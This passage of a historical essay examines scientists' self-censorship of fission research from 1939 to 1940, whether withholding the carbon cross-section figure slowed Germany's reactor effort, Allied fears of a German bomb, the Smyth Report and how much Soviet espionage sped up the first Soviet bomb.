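The French had sent *Nature* a second paper on 7 April, which appeared on the 22nd. It put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the error made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

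In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. He had not been enthusiastic when Szilard described the chain reaction to him five years earlier. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Separately, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office, which decided to pursue the research. Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around the same time, but Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

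Fission had been in print since January, so the number of neutrons seems to have been the important new information. A pact would have hindered German physicists more than British ones. Cambridge would have received the French figures in manuscript, so British physicists could still have warned their government. German physicists would have had to measure the number themselves or wait for someone outside the pact to publish it.

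Szilard wrote to Joliot in July that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense".

### The second attempt

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while most of those in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. A new appeal to Joliot that Szilard drafted in April 1940 shows how little each side knew about the other. Szilard wrote that he was inclined to delay publication, and that he might be able to persuade others in America if the French had adopted such a policy. The French had by then been withholding their work for months.

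Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably run, and he asked the journal not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper to put pressure on Washington. A government committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs had done almost nothing since the previous autumn, and Szilard warned that he would publish unless officials asked him not to and took some action. Albert Einstein passed the warning on in March. When the committee met in April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

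Szilard then persuaded physicists to withhold their papers one at a time. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, held back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but agreed when Pegram asked. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". It described how a reactor would make the element later named plutonium, though Turner did not realise that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that there was an official system for withholding papers. There was no such system, but Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

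The *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who reported making element 93, the first step towards plutonium. They were studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the incident helped settle the argument about secrecy.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already found a way to organise the withholding of results. Szilard and Wigner had told him about the problem at length, and he had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, which placed him in a division of its National Research Council. There he proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts Breit's breakthrough around the beginning of June. The committee covered every field of military interest, and Breit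 chaired its section on uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote asking the journal editors to send him any paper on fission they were unsure about printing. He circulated each one to his members, usually by post, and told the editor whether to print it.

The editors agreed, as did Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. German troops were then chasing what remained of the French army. Within a few weeks Breit's section controlled all American publication on fission, without legal power or government involvement. Before long so many physicists had joined war work that almost no papers came in.

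In the Grace interview, Wellerstein describes how this arrangement gradually gave way to civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, to army secrecy. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary.

### The working parts of the scheme

Szilard expanded his plan as people objected to it. In 1935 he proposed only private circulation. The telegram of March 1939 added the deposit of papers with journals, and a later letter to Briggs added pay.

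| Problem | Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A physicist who waits may lose credit for a discovery | The journal receives the paper as usual and delays printing | The *Physical Review* held the papers and printed many of them in 1946 |
| Laboratories need each other's results | Manuscripts pass privately between cooperating laboratories | Breit circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers |
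| Young researchers need publications to build a career | A special fund adds to their salaries | Briggs's committee stayed almost inactive, and Weart reports no such fund |
| Someone has to judge which papers are dangerous | A committee of physicists reads them | Breit's section did this from the summer of 1940 |

The deposit of papers worked well. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes the folder of letters in which Tate and two colleagues discussed releasing the papers in the spring of 1946. Tate's list had 18 items, including two letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues on the discovery of plutonium. The journal had received them in January and March 1941. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so they had not lost the credit by waiting five years to publish. In 1939 no physicist could have known that the promise would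 be kept, and the French had no precedent to go by.

Private circulation was risky because every extra reader might leak the results. The French raised this objection in 1939, but it mattered less in 1940, when all the readers worked in one country.

### Why one refusal was enough

Most of the physicists who turned Szilard down in 1939 did not want Germany to have a bomb. They doubted that the others would stay silent, and if only they had done so, they would have lost priority and achieved nothing.

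Suppose a laboratory values a successful pact at *S*, publishing at once at *F*, and staying silent while someone else publishes at *L*. It should join only if the chance that everyone else keeps the pact is greater than (*F* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*). With invented values of 10, 6 and 0, that chance must exceed 60 per cent. If there are five other laboratories, each 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The laboratory therefore publishes, even though it would prefer a successful pact and trusts each of the others. With only two others, the chance would be 81 per cent and it would join.

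Each publication also weakens everyone else's reason to wait. Fermi wanted to release the Columbia papers as soon as he heard about the first French note, and Pegram released them after Joliot's refusal. Szilard, however, had argued in March that if the Americans kept withholding their papers, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs. Nobody tested this, and withholding the Columbia papers would not have kept the paper of 22 April from German readers.

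In 1940 laboratories had to trust only a few editors, who could hold back everyone's papers at once, instead of trusting every other laboratory. That would not have worked against Joliot, who could publish in French journals. *Nature* also printed his paper, although the British had expected it to cooperate. By 1940 the war had stopped the French and the British from publishing, so Breit needed only other Americans to cooperate. He also had a position in the National Academy, whereas Szilard in 1939 had been an unemployed refugee writing from a borrowed address.

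### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a different way for one laboratory to undo the restraint of the rest. Several people who all want what is best for the world can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a discovery. Each has only a rough estimate of whether the action would help or harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the person who most overrates the benefit decides for everyone.

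In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people, none of them selfish or biased, sees *V* plus a random error. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If *V* is −1, so that the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone mistakenly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50 per cent for four people and 58 per cent for five.

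Bostrom and his co-authors propose several remedies. People can pool what they know, or they can demand a more favourable estimate before acting alone. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, and its true value varies as much as the errors in estimating it, four people should each act only on an estimate more than one standard deviation above zero. People can also defer to a vote or an institution while privately disagreeing. Fermi did this twice, asking the *Physical Review* to wait in March 1939 and withholding the carbon figure a year later, though he thought secrecy was wrong both times.

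Bostrom and colleagues give the 1939 example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised that fission could lead to a bomb and at first told nobody. He confided in colleagues when war broke out, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. If Weart is right that Thomson had decided to warn the government months earlier, after reading the French paper, this gives Rotblat too much credit.

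Joliot fits the model in some ways. He could publish regardless of what the others decided, and the leading physicists whom Szilard's friends had approached in Britain and America had agreed to wait, some reluctantly. His team also viewed publication unusually favourably, because they expected power stations soon and bombs much later or never.

But in the model, people misjudge the action independently of one another, and Joliot's letter was mostly about what others would do. He accepted a pact in principle but doubted that it covered enough laboratories. If others were about to publish, his own paper would do little extra harm, so someone who wanted the best for the world could reasonably have submitted it. If his colleagues remembered correctly, he was also concerned about priority and funding, which the model leaves out because everyone in it acts for the common good.

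Joliot's belief that the secret was already out was partly right. Newspapers had explained the chain reaction, and his own team had announced that fission released neutrons. But the number of neutrons per fission, which later alarmed Thomson and Harteck, was not yet in print. Pooling information, the simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse, did not help much here. Szilard corrected the mistake about Roberts by cable, but Joliot still refused to withhold his results, probably because laboratories outside the pact could still publish theirs.

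The curse is also a problem only if publication was harmful. The paper of 22 April alerted the British as well as the Germans, and the British later convinced the Americans that a bomb was practical. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, builds on that concession. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that acting on one's own estimate alone is not a stable strategy among rational people, because each would take the others' silence into account.

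Joliot had seen little sign that other physicists were keeping quiet about their work. The most important American in the field had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan to withhold results more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had proposed it to them.

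## Whether withholding slowed the German project

The carbon measurement was the result withheld by American physicists in 1940 that was most likely to have hindered Germany. That spring, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator. Fermi withheld the result at George Pegram's request. In January 1941, physicists in Heidelberg concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. Germany chose heavy water instead, but never had enough of it and never got a reactor to run. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He thought it could also have changed the direction of British and Soviet research, since they too had neglected graphite.

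Most accounts treat the Heidelberg result as a blunder, including Ord's and *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about ninety early reactors and test assemblies. But *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) re-examines the wartime reports and concludes that the main problem was the graphite itself.

### The Heidelberg experiment

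Physicists express the chance that a nucleus captures a passing neutron as an area, called a cross section, as if the nucleus were a target. The unit is the barn, or 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Carbon's capture cross section is about 0.003 barns, while boron's is 767 barns. Four boron atoms among a million carbon atoms therefore absorb about as many neutrons as the carbon does.

In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, estimated carbon's figure at 3 millibarns. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor could not work at all if the figure was above 7.8. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen set out to measure it in January 1941. They built a sphere 110 centimetres across from Siemens electrographite, probably the purest carbon that anyone made in large quantities, put a neutron source in the middle and lowered the sphere into a tank of water.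 Detectors inside the sphere showed how far slow neutrons typically spread before the graphite absorbed them. This distance, the diffusion length *L*, came out at 36 centimetres, whereas Heisenberg's estimate implied 61. The capture cross section follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²),

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how readily a nucleus deflects a neutron without absorbing it. The formula gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite.

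Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of graphite and tested the ash to find out how much of that capture came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, which left about 7.5, give or take 1, for the carbon itself. That was right at Höcker's limit. They concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities would hardly be suitable without enriched uranium.

They made two errors. They took σₛ to be 4 barns, when the modern value is 4.93, and this made their capture figure about a fifth too high. Fermi used almost the same wrong value, which came from a measurement at Columbia in 1935, so the American figures were too high as well. The ash test also missed most of the boron. Some boron atoms sit inside the graphite's crystal structure and escape as oxides when the graphite burns. Nobody fully understood this until the 1950s. Bothe also had a report from another laboratory that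 had looked for boron in electrographite and found none.

Heisenberg later blamed Bothe's result on air between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues rule this out, because 1 per cent of air would have raised the graphite's capture figure to 17.7 millibarns. When they simulated the sphere with modern values and seven boron atoms per million, they got 7.72 millibarns, against 7.68 from Bothe's data. The match is closer than the precision of the data justifies, since an uncertainty of 2 centimetres in *L* means about 11 per cent in the capture figure. Still, it would be unlikely if the experiment had been badly botched.

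### Why American graphite worked

The table gives the main numbers from Park and colleagues. The last column shows the amount of boron, in parts per million by weight, that would capture as many neutrons as all the impurities together.

| Material | Capture, wartime figure (millibarns) | Capture, corrected (millibarns) | Boron equivalent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
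| AGX, National Carbon | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| DCC, U.S. Graphite | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, National Carbon, used in the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Columbia, 1940); 7.5 (Heidelberg, 1941); 4.9 (Chicago, 1942) | 3.2 | none |

Fermi and Anderson's withheld figure of 3.0 is very close to the modern value for pure carbon, although their graphite was impure. They used about four tons of commercial graphite, probably DCC, and considered only water vapour and air as possible impurities. They also used cadmium sheets to screen out slow neutrons. Fermi assumed that cadmium absorbed only slow neutrons, but it absorbs some faster ones too. This error made the capture look smaller than it was, which by luck brought the figure close to the value for pure carbon.

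In January 1941, two weeks before Bothe and Jensen's report, Fermi also tested graphite ash. It captured less than half as many neutrons as a manufacturer's boron analysis had led him to expect. Leo Szilard guessed that boron was escaping with the smoke. The manufacturer's physicist thought such a loss would be small, and another manager at the firm said that boron-free graphite would take more research than the firm wanted to do. The next month, Szilard wrote that work on beryllium and heavy water looked more promising.

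The Americans got their graphite because the Speer company in Pennsylvania, while trying to improve its electrodes, noticed that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery was unusually pure. Two physicists from the project visited in the winter of 1941–42 and had Speer leave out some additives that introduced impurities, although this halved the yield. In May 1942 a test pile of this graphite reached a *k* of 0.995, just short of the 1 that a steady reaction needs. National Carbon then made 250 tons from the same coke under the highest wartime priority. It used hotter furnaces, and its workers' clothes were washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment reached Chicago on 2 December, and the reactor ran that day.

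Compared with AGX, the Kendall coke cut neutron capture by 1.0 millibarn, and the hotter furnaces cut it by another 0.4. Heat could not remove boron, so the choice of coke mattered more. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until the imports stopped in January 1940, and later it had to use coke made from coal.

### What the number could have told German physicists

German physicists already assumed the value for carbon's neutron absorption cross-section, 3.0 millibarns, that the *Physical Review* could have printed in the summer of 1940. Heisenberg was using it. That March, Georg Joos in Göttingen had called carbon the most promising route to a chain reaction, provided it was extremely pure, and had named boron as the most dangerous impurity. In June, Bothe himself proposed immediately building a test assembly of uranium and carbon.

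Fermi's number would have mattered after January 1941, when Bothe's result contradicted it, because it would have suggested that something was wrong with the German sample. German physicists were already close to finding the cause. Wilhelm Hanle, who had worked with Joos, reported that April that Siemens graphite contained between two and ten boron atoms per million. He added that this might explain Bothe's result and that boron could escape during burning. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to about seven. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had used Hanle's finding and the better scattering value he adopted in 1944, he would have got 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, close to the 4.9 that the Manhattan Project was using.

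Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. The German army shared laboratory reports only with those it thought needed them, so Bothe may have missed more because of German secrecy than because of Fermi's silence.

Germans could also have found a low figure in print. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement, apparently without any effect in Germany. In 1942 a German journal printed a table of neutron data that gave carbon 3 millibarns and credited the figure to Bothe. It was an error, perhaps a typing mistake, which Bothe corrected two years later. The table is a weak test of how Germans would have responded to a paper by Fermi in 1940, because Fermi's paper would have been more persuasive, and by 1942 the army had turned away from graphite and people inside the project knew what Bothe had found.

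Even so, a correct absorption figure would not have given the Germans pure coke. In its February 1942 review, the army accepted that boron had inflated Bothe's figure, but it still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. A former Siemens director disputed this in a 1947 letter to Heisenberg, saying that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time and that nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this would probably have been possible if the authorities had been interested enough. Park and colleagues think the director meant graphite made in hotter furnaces, which would have left the boron in place, and no one could remove it with chlorine until 1947. But they have little direct evidence about Siemens's supplies, since the company's head office ended up in the Soviet zone. Hanle had also found that carbon made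 from sugar was nearly free of boron, though a reactor would have needed hundreds of tons of it.

The strongest remaining argument for Weart's view is that a good figure for carbon might have made German physicists more persistent with graphite. The Columbia physicists had such a figure, and they kept testing graphite through two discouraging years until purer coke turned up.

### The army's decision

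By the time the army reviewed graphite, it was already losing interest in the whole project. On 5 December 1941, with German forces stalled outside Moscow, Erich Schumann of Army Ordnance wrote to the institutes that uranium research could continue only if it was certain to find a use in the foreseeable future. Reed dates the letter to two days before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war cannot have prompted it. A conference on 16 December agreed to cut the army's funding and hand control to the civilian Reich Research Council. German industry was producing only about half the steel that the armed forces wanted, and steelmaking, like graphite production, needed coke.

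According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), Heisenberg judged a bomb possible in principle but out of reach during the war, because it would take many years and enormous industrial plants. The government dropped the idea in 1942 and let him continue working on a small test reactor.

German officials seem to have had a fair idea of what a bomb required. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, notes that in 1942 Army Ordnance estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Ord's view that German scientists never considered a fast-neutron bomb. It is also very close to the American committee's range of November 1941, yet the Americans went ahead and the Germans did not.

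Heavy water was a reasonable choice of moderator. Höcker had calculated that it would multiply neutrons about ten times better than carbon for the same amount of uranium. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that a test pile of uranium metal and heavy water at Leipzig in 1942 produced 13 per cent more neutrons than its source supplied. But nearly all the heavy water came from one plant in Norway, which had made only 20 litres a year before the war. The army's review put the plant's output after expansion at a tonne a year. Allied sabotage and bombing later disrupted German supplies. Reed counts about twenty German piles and about sixty American ones. None of the German piles sustained a chain reaction.

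Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a weapon. It would still have had to build plutonium plants and design an implosion bomb while under air attack.

In 2015 Katja Grace published a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusion that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. "In expectation" means on average over all the ways events might have gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publication had a 50 per cent chance of keeping German physicists at work on graphite. They would then have had a 20 per cent chance of finding a pure enough supply, the state a 10 per cent chance of paying for the factories, and the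 engineers a 10 per cent chance of finishing a bomb in time. On these numbers, withholding the figure had a one in a thousand chance of preventing a German bomb. That chance could justify withholding one paper, even though doing so very probably changed nothing.

Szilard tried to hide more than the carbon figure. If the 1939 pact had kept the number of neutrons per fission secret, the German project might have started later, but it would still have faced the same shortages and the same army review.

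### What the Germans knew about the Americans

American state secrecy did hide the Manhattan Project from German scientists. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and most reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. Heisenberg at first suggested that some American amateur had bluffed his government. The transcripts of their conversations are a difficult source, because the German originals are lost and the men may have suspected that someone was listening.

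Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found firmer evidence in a February 1945 letter from J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. German intelligence had radioed an agent in the United States, who was secretly working for the FBI, to ask where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories used large quantities of uranium, and how they shielded workers from radiation. The Germans did not ask about separating uranium-235, and nothing in their questions suggested that anyone in Berlin had heard of the huge graphite reactors already running at Hanford.

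This ignorance probably helped the Allies more than the missing carbon figure did. Wellerstein lists the fact that Germany did not fear an Allied bomb among the reasons it never made a large effort. But secrecy was only partly responsible, because the Germans barely looked for signs of an Allied project. Otto Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had carried nothing on fission since early 1940, which was roughly right. Georgii Flerov had correctly concluded from the same silence that the work had become secret, in time to warn Stalin. German physicists believed they were ahead of everyone else, so the silence did not worry them.

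### A race with one runner

The Allies took German silence as a possible sign of a bomb project. Germans had discovered fission, Heisenberg was still in Germany, and in April 1939 a conference of German officials and physicists had recommended a ban on uranium exports. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* states that by the end of 1942 the Germans thought a bomb project unlikely to succeed, while the leaders of the Manhattan Project still feared a German one. Preston (2017), in a student thesis, argues that uncertainty about the German project and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to build the bomb first, and that they did not know Germany posed no nuclear threat until shortly before it surrendered.

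The British may have had earlier clues. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by the summer of 1942 they had learned that Norwegian heavy water was going to several laboratories, at least one of them purely academic, and did not tell the Americans. Scattered deliveries suggest research rather than production. But they could not show whether Germany was separating uranium-235, which does not require heavy water, so the Americans could not have relied on them.

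To find out how far the German project had got, General Groves sent a team into Europe behind the advancing armies. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the team captured most of the leading German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents. The captured reports described small experiments but no industrial programme. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, wrote in late 1945 that the Germans had known as little about the Allied work as the Allies had about theirs.

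These facts support the harsh judgement that the Manhattan Project deterred nothing in Germany and brought nuclear weapons into the world years early. Its founders thought they were racing Hitler, but from 1942 his government was not trying to build a bomb. American officials later made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. On this argument, a government should make sure that its rival is pursuing a weapon before it races to build one.

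The dates weaken the argument a little. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a large programme in October 1941, two months before Schumann's letter. At that point the German army was still paying for uranium research and had not ruled anything out. But most of the American spending came after the summer of 1942, so reliable news from Berlin in spring 1942 could still have changed a great deal.

The main reply to the charge that the Allies were mistaken to race Germany is that they had no reliable news that Germany was building no bomb. Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and historians still dispute what he said. A government hiding a bomb project would also have denied having one, and Wellerstein thinks that even a flat denial would have changed little, since few people would have believed it without concrete proof.

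Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is building a bomb, *D* the harm if only the enemy gets one, and *C* the harm of building one needlessly. If building your own bomb removes the danger, it is better to build when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). If a Nazi monopoly would be nine times as bad as a needless American bomb, the Americans should build at any *p* above 10 per cent, and in 1942 few informed people would have put it lower. The threshold is tiny if *C* covers only two billion dollars and some scarce engineers, but it could be much higher if *C* also covers the danger of every nuclear crisis that came sooner because the bomb did.

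It is also uncertain how much of the American effort came from fear of Germany. Albert Einstein and Szilard's 1939 warning to Roosevelt about uranium bombs led to the Briggs committee, but Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. The British finding that a bomb was practical would have interested a country at war with Japan even without a German threat. Fear of Germany probably had more effect on the project's pace than on whether it happened. Wellerstein points out that a delay of a few months would have left the United States with no bomb ready before the war ended.

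By the end of 1944, uncertainty about the German project was a much weaker excuse for working on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard that autumn that Germany had no bomb project, and he resigned. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

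## State secrecy, spies and the date of the Soviet bomb

American secrecy kept German intelligence almost entirely ignorant of the Manhattan Project, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Moscow had a British report on the feasibility of a bomb by October 1941 and a description of the American plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945. Soviet designers copied that bomb and tested the copy in August 1949. The leaks almost certainly saved them time, but how much is harder to say because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build an industry to process it.

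### Badges, clearances and the law

*Secrets*, Bernstein's review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes how badge colours at wartime Los Alamos showed how much each wearer could know. Guards' yellow badges let them into the technical areas but gave them no right to classified information. Clerks with blue badges could know names and schedules, and technicians with red ones could know whatever their own jobs required. A white badge gave access to secret data on a need-to-know basis, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium for everyone who wore one. The scheme limited what a disloyal clerk could give away but still let a disloyal physicist learn a great deal.

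Security clearances began as informal agreements and became much stricter. When Bernstein, a young physicist, took a summer job at Los Alamos in 1957, he needed a "Q clearance", and the FBI contacted many of his friends and neighbours before he got one. For his first few days there, nobody told him or his office-mate anything, not even what work to do.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the army to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls under the name Restricted Data. *Liminal 1946* (2013) records how the House of Representatives made the bill harsher in June 1946. The FBI now had to investigate every employee with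 access to Restricted Data, and espionage involving it could be punished by life imprisonment or death.

Because the Act defined Restricted Data by its subject, the category could cover ideas that nobody had taken from the government. In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with a private company, applied for three patents on using lasers in nuclear fusion. Officials told him that his work was classified because scientists in the hydrogen bomb programme had already come up with the same ideas in secret.

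The law came too late to stop the most damaging leaks. Spies at Los Alamos had delivered the bomb's design the year before.

### Why Groves published the Smyth Report

General Groves had run the most secret programme of the war, yet he published a book about it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to Bernstein, he needed to account for the vast sums he had spent. He also wanted the book to limit what people could say, since tens of thousands of former employees had stories to tell and reporters were looking for them. If the facts leaked out piecemeal, nobody would control which ones stayed secret, and Groves feared a quarrel among scientists that would end up in Congress. Some of the scientists wanted instead to give citizens the facts they needed to judge atomic policy.

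Groves thought the general outline would soon come out anyway, so he guarded the technical details. The Smyth Report explained which methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium had worked, and roughly how, but omitted implosion.

The outline gave Soviet engineers a general guide to separating isotopes and a checklist of the problems they would have to solve. It also served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. The Soviet government published a translation that circulated widely enough for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to read a copy in a labour camp and lecture on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

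Soviet readers studied the report closely. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. Poisoning happens when some fission products absorb the neutrons that keep a reactor running. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945 left out the sentence, but the Russian translation included it word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the editions in 1948, concluded that the information had certainly reached Soviet technical staff. The deletion may even have drawn their attention to it.

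Critics of the Smyth Report's release thought Groves had protected the wrong things, because knowing the outline of a successful programme saves a rival from trying everything else. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), judges that in the late 1940s these critics were more right than wrong. Neither Groves nor his critics knew that spies were supplying many of the details he had left out. But Soviet managers could not show stolen documents to most of their engineers, and the report probably helped most with those engineers, since anyone could read it.

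### What the spies passed on

The first important leak was the British MAUD committee's report of July 1941. John Cairncross, a British official, almost certainly gave it to Soviet intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Moscow did nothing with the report for a year because German troops were approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted it. When Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, saw the document in late 1942, he reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

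In 1941, just before the German invasion, two of those scientists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated on their own that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD committee's estimate. They started from a paper on critical mass that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in a Cambridge journal. The paper contained one of the ideas behind the committee's secret report, and Peierls later recalled wondering whether he should have published it.

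Soviet intelligence did badly when it chose its own targets. Moscow sent its New York station a list of leading American scientists to approach, but for several years the station failed to make contact with any of them, according to another interview from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The two most useful sources volunteered. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered his help there and later went to Los Alamos with the British team. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He wanted to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail, and decades later he suggested that he might have helped prevent an atomic war.

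Fuchs, Hall and several others supplied reports on separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant, data on reactors and a description of the plutonium bomb. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic intelligence department after the war, found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

One of the most useful facts was that spontaneous fission makes reactor plutonium unusable in a gun bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, and Holloway says the problem was totally new to them. Without the warning, they might have worked on a plutonium gun for years, until their own reactors made enough plutonium for them to discover the mistake. They might also have caught it sooner, because Georgii Flerov, a co-discoverer of spontaneous fission, worked on the project.

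### How Soviet managers used it

Only Kurchatov received all the intelligence. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study based on Russian sources, says that Kurchatov needed special permission to pass parts of it to Khariton, the chief designer, and a few others. Khariton saw sketches of the bomb in the summer of 1945, according to The Independent. Many of the other physicists thought that a second Soviet team was working on the same problems. They admired Kurchatov's scientific intuition, but his insights often came from intelligence documents in his safe. In one story, he compared a new formula with the American papers and sent its author away to try again.

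This was a wasteful way to use stolen research. The physicists still had to do the calculations and experiments, though Kurchatov could steer them away from dead ends and tell when they had gone wrong. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". The material also had gaps. Shamberg reports that the designers had data on the nuclear charge but not on how to detonate it.

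Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. A proven design was also safer for them personally. Beria distrusted his scientists so much that, after the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one looked the same.

Copying forced the Soviet designers to slow down work on a better bomb of their own. They began testing parts of it in the spring of 1948 and exploded it in 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim of some former intelligence officers that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. They had professional reasons to say so, but the 1951 test shows that Soviet designers could do more than copy.

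### How much time the spying saved

The best-known estimate comes from Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who told a magazine in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), Dean reasoned that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Dean was well placed to judge what Fuchs could have given away, but he could not know how much of it Soviet scientists already had or how they used the rest.

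Holloway had much better evidence about the Soviet side, because he interviewed Khariton and other veterans of the project. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of his view, spying saved the project months or even years. Burr (2009), an account of how American intelligence discovered the Soviet test, cites Holloway's book for an estimate of "a year or two". In the 2018 interview, after many more Soviet documents had become public, Holloway said only that the project would have gone more slowly without the spies' intelligence.

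*Catching Fuchs*, a review in History Today by the former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite, mentions a recent estimate of six months to two years but does not explain how it was reached.

These figures provide only weak support for one another, because Burr's comes from Holloway and none of them rests on a detailed calculation. Dean and Braithwaite were also discussing Fuchs alone, while Holloway was discussing all the espionage. If Fuchs had never spied, Moscow would still have had Hall's description of the bomb. Losing every source would have mattered more, and would also have deprived Moscow of the early reports that helped start the Soviet programme in 1942.

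### Uranium and the factories

Even perfect drawings would have been useless without plutonium, and the Soviet Union could not make plutonium without uranium. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where the uranium would come from. The mines in Central Asia had only 565 workers that April, and donkeys and camels carried some of the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. Kurchatov needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal for his first experimental reactor alone.

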